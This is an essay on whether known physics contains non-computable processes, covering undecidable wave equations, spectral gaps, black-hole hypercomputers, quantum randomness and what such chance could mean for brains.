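Functionalists are in a somewhat better position, though. They can suppose that experience depends on the same processes that lead people to talk about it, such as those the brain uses to keep track of its own states. A simulation that reproduced those processes would be right about its experience for the same reason people are. If experience depends instead on being alive or on physical integration, a theory has to explain separately why people's reports are accurate. Evolution may explain this, if in animals the property and the processes behind the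 reports always developed together. But this explanation would give no reason to trust, or to dismiss, the reports of a machine that had one without the other.

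## Whether known physics contains non-computable processes

Penrose looked for a new law of nature because he thought the known laws were essentially computable. The argument that a computer could simulate a brain relies on the same judgement. If that judgement is wrong, a brain might do something non-computable without new physics or a soul. Copeland and Shagrir agree that the known laws mostly give rise to computable functions, but mathematicians and physicists have found several apparent exceptions. Each needs something unlimited, such as precision, size, time or memory.

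### A wave with a non-computable future

The wave equation describes sound and light. In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying this equation in three-dimensional space can start with a computable shape and later have a shape that is not computable, even though the equation completely determines it. This threatens the bold thesis, according to which a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system.

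A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting wave is at rest and looks the same in every direction from a central point, so its height *f*(*r*) depends only on the distance *r* from the centre. In units where waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time 1 is

f(1) + f′(1)

where f′(1) is the slope of the starting wave at distance 1. The wave converges on the centre from all sides, and a steep slope at the start becomes a large height there.

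Now build the starting wave from ripples, one for each program that halts. If the *n*th program halts after *s* steps, add the ripple

2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ˢ × sin(2ˢ(r − 1))

This ripple is never higher than 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ˢ, but its slope at distance 1 is 2⁻ⁿ. The starting heights are computable. To find them to within 1/2ᵏ, a program can run the first *k* programs for *k* steps each and add up the ripples of those that halt, because the ripples it misses add up to less than 1/2ᵏ. But the slope of the starting heights at distance 1 is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that ever halt. This is the non-computable number from earlier, whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Since every ripple has zero height at distance 1, the height at the centre at time 1 equals that number.

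The non-computable information was therefore already in the slopes of the starting wave. Weihrauch and Zhong (2002) proved in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* that if a program can approximate the slopes as well as the heights, the later heights are always computable. Jeffrey Ketland (2000) explains in *Re: non-computable waves* that Pour-El and Richards' non-computability result depends on measuring closeness by height. They had also found that if two waves count as close only when their difference has little energy, a computable start always has a computable future, because a wave's energy depends on its slopes.

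Could anyone use such a wave to outdo a Turing machine? Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways to try:

- Experimenters could prepare the starting wave exactly. But they can check only finitely many facts about a wave, so they could never guarantee that they had the right one.
- They could prepare better and better approximations to its heights. But the later waves need not settle down to anything, because two waves with almost the same heights can have very different slopes.
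- They could approximate the heights and the slopes. The later waves would then converge on the non-computable one, but no program can list the slopes to aim for. In the example above, the experimenters would have to know which programs halt before they began.

The ripples are also physically unrealistic. If the unit of distance is a metre, a program that halts after 120 steps corresponds to ripples about 5 × 10⁻³⁶ metres long. This is shorter than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. Air and water consist of atoms, so waves in them can't have ripples anywhere near that fine.

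The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave similar reasons for thinking that the result does not refute the bold thesis, but he thought it did show that a physical law need not preserve computability. Some laws do preserve it, such as the heat equation, under which a computable initial state always leads to computable later states. Weihrauch reports Zhong's proof that the Schrödinger equation for a single particle is computable too.

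### Questions about all of the future

Moore's particle, which bounces between mirrors in a square, challenges only the super-bold thesis. The digits of the particle's position encode the tape of a Turing machine, and each round of bounces changes those digits as one step of the machine would. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter the region that represents halting. By Rice's theorem, almost every other question about the unlimited future of a universal machine is also undecidable.

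This system needs unlimited precision. Pitowsky calculated that predicting the particle's position after *k* rounds, even to within half the width of the square, requires knowing its starting position to within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of the width. In a square one metre wide, 33 rounds require accuracy finer than the width of a hydrogen atom.

Even if the mirrors were perfect, every bounce would be computable. A program can find the particle's position after a million rounds by simulating those rounds. The undecidable question is whether the particle *ever* enters the region, which concerns infinitely many rounds. The particle's next bounce depends only on its current position and motion, not on the answer to that question.

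Penrose's imaginary universe is different, because its law makes each state depend on whether some program will ever halt. Simulating even one step of that universe would require a method for settling such questions. An undecidable question therefore counts against the bold thesis only if the system's next state depends on the answer.

The undecidability of halting also depends on unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with *b* bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must repeat a state and then loop forever. An ordinary program with more memory can therefore determine whether it halts. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the super-bold thesis is partly a claim about resources. If it is true, the universe cannot supply unlimited memory, because the other parts of a universal machine are easy to build.

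### Materials with an undecidable energy gap

A quantum system has a lowest possible energy. Some materials have a spectral gap, meaning the next possible energy is at least a fixed amount higher, however large the sample. In gapless materials, the possible energies form a continuous range starting from the lowest. The difference affects how a material behaves at low temperatures, and many famous problems in physics are about whether a particular system has a gap.

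Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every material, even among those that are definitely one or the other. They considered particles on a square grid in which each interacts only with its neighbours, and the same interactions apply everywhere. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about energy:

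1. They choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy state of a row of particles contains the whole history of a Turing machine's run, as a superposition of all its steps. The machine's input, *n*, is written into the strengths of the interactions.
2. They give the machine's halting state a little extra energy, so the lowest energy is higher if the machine halts.
3. This difference shrinks as the row gets longer, so they add a pattern of tiles that never repeats but contains squares of many sizes. A copy of the machine runs along an edge of every square. In a larger grid more copies have room to halt, and their extra energies add up.
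4. They couple all of this to a simple system with a gap and another without one. If the machine halts on *n*, the combined material has a gap. If it runs forever, the material is gapless.

An algorithm that could always detect a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

For any finite grid, a computer can calculate the possible energies, because a finite table of numbers determines them. A material whose machine eventually halts looks gapless on small grids, but a gap suddenly appears once the grid reaches a certain size. No algorithm can predict that size for every *n*, so physicists cannot always learn the behaviour of an infinite sample by extrapolating from ever larger finite ones. Copeland and Shagrir treat this as a challenge to the super-bold thesis, because it concerns a sequence of samples that grows without limit.

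It was not obvious that the result would extend to a single line of particles. Tiles on a line cannot force a non-repeating pattern, because there are only finitely many kinds of tile, and once one kind appears a second time, the stretch between them can repeat forever. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) instead uses interactions that divide the line into segments whose length depends on when the machine halts. In this version, halting makes the material gapless.

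That construction is extremely delicate. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) show that adding an energy penalty to each boundary between segments, however small, makes the problem decidable. The original design relies on an exact cancellation that leaves a small energy advantage for forming segments. This advantage shrinks so fast with length that for segments of ten particles it is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, in units where the interactions have a strength of about 1. Beyond some length, the penalty outweighs the advantage, so a machine that needs a longer segment to halt has the same effect as one that never halts, and a program has to check only finitely many lengths.

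It is unclear whether the two-dimensional result is as fragile, since the tile pattern there is rigid. Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial, and they did not know whether the result would survive small changes in the interactions or hold for particles with only a few possible states. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) surveys many other undecidable problems, including whether certain sequences of results can ever occur when someone repeats a quantum measurement, which also refers to an unlimited series of events.

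### A computer outside a black hole

The most ambitious proposal is a device that would tell its user whether any given program halts. If it could be built, it would refute the modest thesis, and therefore all three. The proposal relies on relativity, which allows different amounts of time to pass for two people. In some possible spacetimes the difference is infinite, so one person's endless future lies entirely in the past of a moment that the other reaches after a finite time. Pitowsky described a version in 1987 in which a mathematician orbits the earth at extreme speeds while generations of students check Fermat's last theorem case by case.

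Later versions use a large, slowly rotating black hole, which in theory has an outer horizon and, inside it, an inner one. According to *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009), the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. An observer gives a program to a computer that orbits the black hole, and writes down "never halts" as a provisional answer.
2. The computer runs the program. It sends a signal to the observer if the program halts, and otherwise sends nothing.
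3. The observer falls through the outer horizon towards the inner one. From there, the computer's clock seems to run faster and faster.
4. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the answer to "halts".
5. The observer reaches the inner horizon after a finite time, perhaps an hour. By then, the computer's entire infinite future is in the observer's past, so no signal can still be on its way and the answer is final.

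This is the method of a trial-and-error machine, except that the black hole would also let the observer know when the answer is final. Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, give the example of a computer searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If no signal came, the observer would know that the axioms were consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

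A less serious objection is that the difference in gravity between head and feet would eventually tear apart an observer falling into a non-rotating black hole. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that these tidal forces can be negligible in a slowly rotating black hole.

The first problem concerns the signal. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out that light from the computer would gain energy on its way to the observer, by a factor that grows without limit the later it is sent. A single late signal could destroy the observer. Németi and colleagues have proposed several solutions. In one, the computer keeps track of the time and compensates by sending later signals at lower frequencies. But the frequency would also have to fall without limit, and eventually the wavelength would be larger than the black hole.

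The second objection is that the computer needs unlimited memory, because some programs that never halt use more and more of it. With a fixed amount, it could solve the halting problem only for programs that fit in that memory, and an ordinary computer with more memory could do the same by running each program until it halted or repeated a state. Unlimited memory seems to need unlimited matter and energy, and Aaronson has argued that this conflicts with basic principles of quantum gravity. Németi and a colleague have offered an answer to this objection too, but Copeland and Shagrir still treat the problem as open.

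It is also unclear whether nature contains black holes of the right kind. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) notes that the required spacetimes conflict with the cosmic censorship hypothesis. In its strong form, this says roughly that in any realistic universe the past determines everything an observer can ever see. This breaks down at the inner horizon, and *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) examines the link. Penrose himself proposed the hypothesis, which, if true, rules out the best-known design for a non-computable machine. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes also evaporate, and although this takes an enormous time, the computer has to orbit forever.

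Németi and his co-authors are more hopeful, saying that their device conflicts with no accepted scientific principle and that people might "even build" one some day. If they are right and the device counts as computing, the modest thesis is false. Copeland and Shagrir think that it does count under several accounts of physical computation, but not if computing means following an algorithm in the classical sense, because such an algorithm has no step that comes after infinitely many others.

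### Quantities with infinitely many digits

As Piccinini's point about continuous quantities showed, the bold thesis is false even for a warming kettle if it requires a machine to take in and print exact values. A more careful version requires only approximations, so the infinitely many digits of the kettle's temperature do not count against it.

A non-computable quantity would matter if someone could read its digits without limit. Suppose a rod's length in metres were exactly the number whose *n*th binary digit records whether the *n*th program halts. Measuring the rod would solve the halting problem, but reading the hundredth digit would mean measuring to about 10⁻³⁰ metres, far less than the width of a proton. Physicists have measured the electron's magnetic moment, one of the most precisely measured quantities in science, to about one part in 10¹³, or 43 binary digits. Any such finite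 string of digits is computable, so no finite set of measurements could refute what nLab calls the strong physical thesis, the claim that every number found by experiment is computable.

### Where the known theories run out

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* In a blowup, a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Both proofs concern equations that treat a fluid as continuous. A real fluid consists of molecules,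 so the equations stop describing it before the speed becomes infinite. Blowup also does not make the flow non-computable. Until the blowup, a program can compute the flow to any accuracy by using a fine enough grid, and a proof that some flows blow up does not imply that predicting which ones do is undecidable.

A gap in the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and all forces except gravity, bears more directly on computability. Physicists simulate the strong nuclear force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid and making the grid finer until the results settle. This is harder for the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. (Roughly, a particle is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion, and left-handed if it points the other way.) Physicists call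 a theory like this chiral.

In 1981, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under apparently natural assumptions, every left-handed particle on a grid comes with an unwanted right-handed partner. A line of evenly spaced points shows why. On a grid, momentum works like an angle, so increasing it far enough brings it back to where it began. The graph of energy against momentum must therefore return to its starting point, and if it crosses zero on the way up, it must cross zero again on the way down. A massless particle's energy increases with momentum if it moves right and decreases if it moves left, so the upward crossing behaves like a particle that moves right and the downward crossing like one that moves left.

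Physicists have found ways around these assumptions. In 1992, David Kaplan suggested adding an extra dimension so that left-handed particles live on one edge of a slab and right-handed ones on the other. This works well for the strong force, which treats both kinds alike. For the weak force, physicists also need to remove the particles on the far edge without spoiling the theory. In 2022, a computer simulation did this for a simple model with one dimension of space by making the unwanted particles interact so strongly that they became heavy. In 2024, Kaplan proposed a shape with only one edge, though other physicists questioned whether it would give the right theory. As of 2024, physicists had not agreed on a way to put the whole Standard Model on a grid.

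This matters for arguments like Arrighi and Dowek's, which treat space as discrete. If no grid could reproduce the Standard Model, their proof would not apply to it. Physicists lack a method for putting the full Standard Model on a grid, but they have not proved that none can exist. They already predict many effects of the weak force very accurately by adding up smaller and smaller corrections, each of which a computer can calculate. The weak force also has almost no effect on chemistry, so a simulation of a brain could probably do without treating it exactly.

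Physicists know much less about quantum gravity, for which they have no agreed theory. In 1986, Robert Geroch and James Hartle pointed out that one approach, which finds probabilities by adding up contributions from every possible shape of spacetime, might give predictions that no algorithm can calculate. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions of a four-dimensional space describe the same shape, so a program could not be sure of counting each shape once. If nature worked this way, the bold thesis could be false. Copeland and Shagrir report that Geroch and Hartle thought physicists should find this no more disturbing than mathematicians find unsolvable problems.

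The difficulty comes from including spaces of unlimited complexity. If the more complicated spaces contribute very little, finitely many would be enough for any given accuracy, and non-computability would appear only as the required accuracy increased without limit. Bekenstein's limit on information is evidence against non-computability, since it suggests that a finite region has only finitely many distinguishable states. The gravity between parts of a neuron is far too weak to affect its chemistry, so quantum gravity would matter to brains only through something like the collapse of quantum states that Penrose proposed.

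### Incompleteness and the simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue on logical grounds that physics is not fully computable. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a consistent formal system that has finitely many axioms and can express arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language have no proof in the system. They say these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole. They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation runs on an algorithm and would leave these facts out.

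Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino add a non-computable "truth predicate" that certifies true statements the axioms can't prove, and they suggest that it exists in nature. They use the Lucas–Penrose argument to support the idea that people can grasp such truths, and connect it with Penrose's account of wave function collapse. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) goes further, suggesting that a form of understanding similar to consciousness exists outside spacetime and gives rise to it, and that human consciousness is a local, limited version of it.

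Redden's *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) objects that Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what a program can run. His counterexample is the Game of Life. Some of its patterns imitate Turing machines, so any consistent set of axioms for it will leave some truths unproved, such as that a certain pattern never settles down. If their reasoning were right, no computer could run the Game of Life, but a phone can. Redden argues that they would need to show that nature has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. The Substack essay *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* makes the same objection.

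The objection seems decisive. The argument also gives no reason to identify Gödel's unprovable statements with the states of black holes. Gödel's theorem provides statements such as "this search will never find a contradiction", which describe an unlimited search, not what is in any place at any time. As evidence for their truth predicate, Faizal and colleagues cite results like the spectral gap theorem. But undecidability applies to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, some very short program prints the right answer, even if nobody can prove which program that is. A property can also be decidable without being provable, and *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) is about one such property of quantum systems.

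*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) adds that Gödel's theorem does not prevent physicists from stating an individual theory as a list of axioms. If a theory cannot prove a statement physicists need, they can adopt other axioms that do prove it. The new theory will also have unprovable statements, but a prediction requires only calculating what the laws imply for a particular case.

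### What a warm brain could supply

The proposed counterexamples need different things:

| Proposed counterexample | Thesis it threatens | What has to be unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Wave with a computable start | Bold | Fineness of the starting wave |
| Particle among mirrors | Super-bold | Precision of positions and mirrors |
| Spectral gap | Super-bold | Size of the material, and exactness of its interactions |
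| Computer outside a black hole | Modest, and so all three | Running time, memory and energy |
| Sum over shapes of spacetime | Bold | Complexity of the shapes |

A brain has a limited size and lifetime and contains no black holes. Its most promising resource is precision, because the voltages and concentrations in neurons seem to vary continuously. If the digits of these quantities could store unlimited information, a brain might do in a small space what Moore's particle does in its square.

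Heat prevents this. Random motion of charges makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. At body temperature, with a typical capacity of 100 picofarads, this is about 6.5 microvolts. The voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, or 15,000 times as much, so at any moment it can carry at most about 14 reliable binary digits. With a starting position that accurate, one could follow Moore's particle for only 13 rounds. Other sources of noise, such as channels opening and closing at random, reduce the accuracy further.

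A brain can store more digits by spreading them over many neurons, but each part still holds a fixed number of reliable digits, much as in a digital computer's memory, so the total is finite. A system with finitely many distinguishable states cannot do anything non-computable except through randomness.

Copeland argues in *Physical Uncomputability* (2017) that physics might turn out to be non-computable even in a finite universe. A small region could in principle have infinitely many distinguishable states, and some unknown law could act on them in a non-computable way. For brains to use this, the fine differences between those states would have to survive the brain's heat and affect when neurons fire. None of the proposals above suggests how either could happen in a neuron.

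## Whether chance in nature makes it non-computable

A brain with finitely many distinguishable states could still do something non-computable if chance affects what it does. Standard quantum theory gives only the probability of each measurement result and implies that nothing else determines which one occurs. If so, no program could always predict the next result, and some writers conclude that nature can do things no Turing machine can.

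This argument often conflates a machine whose rules allow more than one next step, a machine that tosses coins, and a world in which events happen by chance.

### Choices and coins

A non-deterministic machine's rules sometimes allow several next steps. It counts as solving a problem if at least one of its possible runs reaches a solution, so its definition does not involve chance. Suppose such a machine must find out whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 9. It chooses whether to include each number and then checks the total. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible runs, and the one that includes only 3 and 6 reaches a solution.

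An ordinary Turing machine can solve the problem by trying all eight runs. If some runs might never end, it can follow every run for one step, then every run for two steps, and so on, so it will eventually find any solution. With *n* two-way choices there are 2ⁿ runs, and trying them all can take an enormous time, but computability sets no time limit, so non-deterministic machines can't compute anything that ordinary ones can't.

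A probabilistic machine makes its choices by chance. Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone explain in *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (2024) that definitions vary. Gill's version from the 1970s tosses a fair coin, while Santos's 1969 version can give each possible step any probability. Because such a machine may give different answers for the same input, we also need to define when it computes a function. One common definition requires it to give the right answer with a probability of more than a half for every input.

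Ord and Kieu explain in *Using biased coins as oracles* why fair coins add nothing under this definition. An ordinary machine can follow every possible run and keep a running total of the probability of each answer. With three tosses, each run has a probability of 1/8. If five of the eight runs end in "yes", the total for "yes" reaches 5/8, and the machine prints "yes" because no other answer can also have a probability of more than a half.

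Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro had proved a more general result in 1956. They showed that if a machine that tosses coins has any chance above zero of printing a particular list, even an infinite one, then an ordinary machine can print that list too, provided that the coin's probability of landing heads is a computable number. If the chance is one in a million, some finite series of opening tosses raises it above a half. An ordinary machine can have those tosses built into its program and then keep running totals as before.

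The theorem does not cover speed, and chance can make a computation faster. Some of the first fast tests for whether a large number is prime used random choices, although mathematicians later found a fast test that does not.

The 1956 theorem is about printing a particular sequence. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, sets out the proof and then objects that the result seems to be nonsense, because a machine that copies down its coin tosses forever will almost certainly print a non-computable sequence, which no ordinary machine can do. But that machine has no chance of printing any sequence specified beforehand, such as the answers to the halting problem. It can only do a task like "print some non-computable sequence", which has countless correct answers. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) makes the same distinction,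 noting that random numbers help with some tasks that accept any sequence of a certain kind.

### A coin with a non-computable bias

The theorem has an exception. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is exactly the non-computable number from earlier whose binary digits record which programs halt. Anyone who tossed this coin often enough could estimate the probability from the proportion of heads and read off which programs halt.

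Ord and Kieu calculate how many tosses this would take. The variance of the proportion of heads in *n* tosses is at most 1/(4n). A standard inequality then implies that the chance of an error of 1/2ᵏ or more is at most

4ᵏ / (4n)

Reducing this chance to a quarter takes *n* = 4ᵏ tosses, so each extra binary digit of accuracy quadruples the number of tosses. Ten digits take about a million tosses, and fifty take about 10³⁰. At a billion tosses a second, fifty digits would take 40 trillion years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

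Even an accurate estimate may leave a digit in doubt. In binary, 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 are very close but differ in their first digit after the point. Ord and Kieu keep tossing until the digits after the one they want include both a 0 and a 1, so that a small correction could not change that digit.

Coins with non-computable biases may be common. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are non-computable, so a bias picked at random would almost certainly be too. But such a coin would almost certainly not help solve the halting problem. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) cites a theorem by the logician Gerald Sacks about machines that are given a random sequence. If the sequences that let a machine compute a particular number have a total probability above zero, then an ordinary machine can compute that number without help. Ordinary machines cannot solve the halting problem, so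 the sequences that would let a machine solve it must have a total probability of zero. A coin could therefore help only if its bias were in a set whose total probability is also zero.

Ord and Kieu suggest that quantum particles could serve as coins, since the probability of a measurement result can be any number between 0 and 1. Measuring a particle destroys its original state, and under quantum theory nobody can perfectly copy an unknown state, so experimenters would need a new particle for each toss. The probabilities could vary from one particle to the next, as long as their average was exactly the right number. Ord and Kieu think it unlikely that anyone could control the equipment well enough to make the average exactly equal a useful number.

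A non-computable probability would be similarly hard to learn from a synapse. If a synapse released its chemical signal with a fixed non-computable probability and received one impulse a second, learning ten binary digits of that probability would take about 12 days, and learning twenty would take about 35,000 years. The probability would have to stay exactly the same throughout, but synapses change with use.

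### Why random sequences are not computable

A fair coin tossed forever almost certainly produces a non-computable sequence. Each computable sequence has a program that generates it, so we can number these sequences. The chance that the coin matches the first one for 11 tosses is 1/2¹¹, the chance that it matches the second for 12 tosses is 1/2¹², and so on. These chances add up to 1/2¹⁰, so the chance that the coin matches any computable sequence forever is less than one in a thousand. Starting at 101 tosses instead of 11 lowers the total to 1/2¹⁰⁰, and we can start at any number we like, so the chance must be zero.

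An outcome with probability zero can still happen here. Every infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero, including the one the coin produces, and the coin could land heads forever.

The mathematician Cristian Calude and the physicist Karl Svozil make a stronger claim in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*. They argue that an ideal quantum coin flipped forever could *never* produce a computable sequence, such as all zeros or the binary digits of π.

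Some arguments that quantum randomness is non-computable rely on a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. For some particles, physicists can measure a yes-or-no property along any direction in space, and measuring it along three perpendicular directions together always gives exactly one "yes". Kochen and Specker assumed that the answer for a direction does not depend on which other two directions are measured with it. They then found a finite set of directions for which no answers fixed in advance give exactly one "yes" in every perpendicular trio. Under that assumption, at least some of the answers do not exist before the measurement.

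Calude and Svozil reason that a program could print the measurement results only if each result had a definite value beforehand. Since the results have no such values, no program can print them.

The step from "a program could print the results" to "the results had definite values beforehand" is doubtful. It depends on computable results being determined, and the earlier example of a coin that always happens to land heads shows that they need not be. Without this step, we can conclude only that a computable sequence has a probability of zero, though for practical purposes this is just as good.

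Another gap in the argument is that Kochen and Specker's theorem does not show which questions lack definite answers. A "demon" could therefore give definite answers to all the questions that physicists actually ask. Abbott, Calude and colleagues closed this gap in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2012) by finding pairs of questions where, if the answer to the first is definitely "yes", the second cannot have a definite answer. Physicists can prepare a particle to give "yes" to the first question and then ask the second.

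The theorem requires measurements with at least three possible results, so it does not cover the simplest quantum coin, a photon that either passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. For systems with only two possible results, physicists can still appeal to complementarity, the principle that they cannot measure certain pairs of properties precisely at the same time. But *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) shows that complementarity is compatible with computable sequences of results.

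### Deterministic rivals to quantum theory

A theory can avoid Kochen and Specker's conclusion if it lets the result of one measurement depend on what else physicists measure. Bohmian mechanics does this. Its particles always have definite positions, which determine the result of every measurement. One might hope that such a theory would make nature both deterministic and computable.

Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, proved that this would have a strange consequence. They consider a Bell test, in which two people, Alice and Bob, are a long way apart and each measure one particle from a pair. In each round, they each pick one of two settings and get one of two results. John Bell showed that quantum theory predicts correlations between their results that the particles could not produce by carrying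 fixed instructions, and experiments have found these correlations. In a deterministic theory, the result on one side must therefore sometimes depend on the setting on the other.

This influence need not let Alice send messages, because Bob may be unable to tell from his result which setting she chose. But if a program determines the results, he can learn to tell:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a schedule that mixes practice rounds and message rounds. In practice rounds, they use settings they agreed on beforehand. In message rounds, Alice's setting is one bit of her message.
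2. After each practice round, Bob goes through a list of all the programs that run within a certain time limit, and picks the first one that fits his results so far. The right program is on the list, so after finitely many mistakes he settles on one that predicts his results correctly.
3. In each message round, Bob uses this program to look for a setting that would give him one result if Alice chose 0 and the other if she chose 1. If there is one, he uses it and reads her bit from his result.

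The schedule must look random to every program that runs within the time limit. Otherwise the particles might follow one pattern in practice rounds and a different one in message rounds. A slower program can generate such a schedule, so Alice and Bob don't need a source of true randomness. Bob never knows for certain that he has found the right program, but he will find it after a finite time. If he and Alice are far enough apart, her message reaches him before light could.

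The proof assumes that Alice and Bob know a limit on how long nature's program takes. Bendersky and colleagues think this is reasonable because physics limits how many steps a given mass can compute in a second. By their formula, the limit for one kilogram is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Under this assumption, and if no signal can travel faster than light, any deterministic theory that matches the experiments must be non-computable.

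Bohmian mechanics remains viable because it assumes that particles' starting positions are random and that nobody can know them exactly. Its non-computable information can therefore come entirely from those positions, and its laws can be computable.

*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) describes a related finding. If nothing can signal faster than light and the experimenters' choices of settings are sufficiently non-computable, then the particles' results must be non-computable too. So if people's choices were non-computable in this way, the particles' results would be as well.

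These theorems leave room for Penrose's idea that a non-computable law selects the result of each collapse. An observer might reasonably describe such a law as a mixture of computable rules and chance, because a finite program combined with an infinite table of random bits can represent any non-computable function. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) cites Taner Edis's proof of this result.

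A sequence can pass every computable test of randomness and still contain the answers to the halting problem. One example is the binary digits of Ω, the probability that a program halts if we choose each of its binary digits by tossing a fair coin. The programming language must be one where no complete program is the beginning of another. If we know the first *n* digits of Ω, we can run all the programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted. Once the total matches those digits, no other program of up to *n* digits will ever halt, because its probability would raise the total above Ω.

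If quantum collapses produced the digits of Ω, physicists would see what looked like fair coin tosses, and a brain with unlimited time could use them to solve the halting problem. By Sacks's theorem, real coin tosses have probability zero of producing a sequence that can be used this way. Penrose therefore needs a law whose results only look like chance, and the randomness seen in quantum results gives no reason to prefer such a law to chance.

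### What it takes to simulate chance

Suppose each of a thousand radioactive atoms has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour. A program can calculate the probability of every possible outcome. With a source of random numbers, it can also produce outcomes with the right frequencies. But no program can always predict which atoms will decay.

Whether chance refutes the bold thesis depends on which of these counts as simulating the atoms. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if unlimited memory and genuine randomness are both physically possible, because a physical system could then keep printing a sequence that no Turing machine can print. They consider it an open question whether such systems are possible.

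Copeland and Shagrir disagree about the modest thesis, which covers only what physical computers compute. Copeland thinks that a computer with a random element would refute it, given unlimited memory. Shagrir disagrees because he thinks that such a computer does not *compute* the sequence it prints. Piccinini sides with Shagrir. In *Randomness and Computation*, a post on The Brains Blog, he recalls asking the computability theorists Michael Rabin and Martin Davis, who both agreed with him. Rabin's reason was that a computation must be repeatable, and a random process is not. The philosopher Pete Mandik commented that a random process could still be part of a computation, as when a program uses random numbers to estimate an average.

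Requiring a simulation to reproduce the actual history seems too strict for the bold thesis. A second sample of a thousand atoms, prepared in exactly the same way, would almost certainly have a different history, so even a perfect physical duplicate would fail to simulate the original. If a duplicate of someone's brain could make different choices from the original because of chance, we can't fault a computer for doing so too. The sensible requirement is to match the probabilities, and chance does not prevent a computer from doing that if the probabilities are computable.

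A Turing machine has no source of randomness, but it can imitate one. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, quote Turing's 1948 description of machines that only appear to be partly random, for example because they use the digits of π instead of dice. After any finite time, some ordinary program fits the record of what a random system has done, though Szangolies points out that the program may be as long as the record and useless for predicting what comes next.

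People who accept the many-worlds interpretation, in which every quantum result happens in its own branch, can answer differently. On their view, the quantum state of the whole universe changes deterministically, so a program can simulate it by computing every branch, just as an ordinary machine can follow every run of a non-deterministic one. For example, three quantum coin tosses produce eight branches, with records from 000 to 111, and a short program can list them all.

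On the many-worlds view, a person in one of these branches sees a record that looks random, and if the tosses went on forever, the records in almost all branches would be non-computable. A simple program can still generate all the possible records together, even though most of them have no program that generates them individually. No program can predict which record "I" will see, but on this view that is because my successors see all of them.

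### What chance could do for a mind

Calude and Svozil (2012), in *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, argue that quantum randomness crosses the Turing barrier. They say a truly random system "outperforms" any known computing machinery in unpredictability, and unpredictability is what chance provides. But in their earlier paper they noted that their result does not show that quantum random bits would make computers more powerful. The 1956 theorem and Sacks's theorem suggest that they would not. A brain with access to perfect randomness still could not solve the halting problem or recognise which formal systems are consistent.

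Unpredictability can be useful. An animal that dodges at random is harder to catch, and a person stuck on a problem may do better by trying something random than by repeating the same approach. Turing thought that a random element might be useful in an intelligent machine. But a laptop can get the same benefits from a cheap random number generator. If chance makes the brain non-computable, it does so only in the sense that a Geiger counter, which clicks at random times, is also non-computable.

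Chance does not give people control over their choices either. Suppose I prefer tea to coffee, which gives me a 90% chance of choosing tea, and a quantum event in my brain determines which I choose. My preference explains why tea was likely. But if I end up with coffee, nothing about me explains why the less likely result happened this time. No one, including me, could have predicted my choice with certainty.

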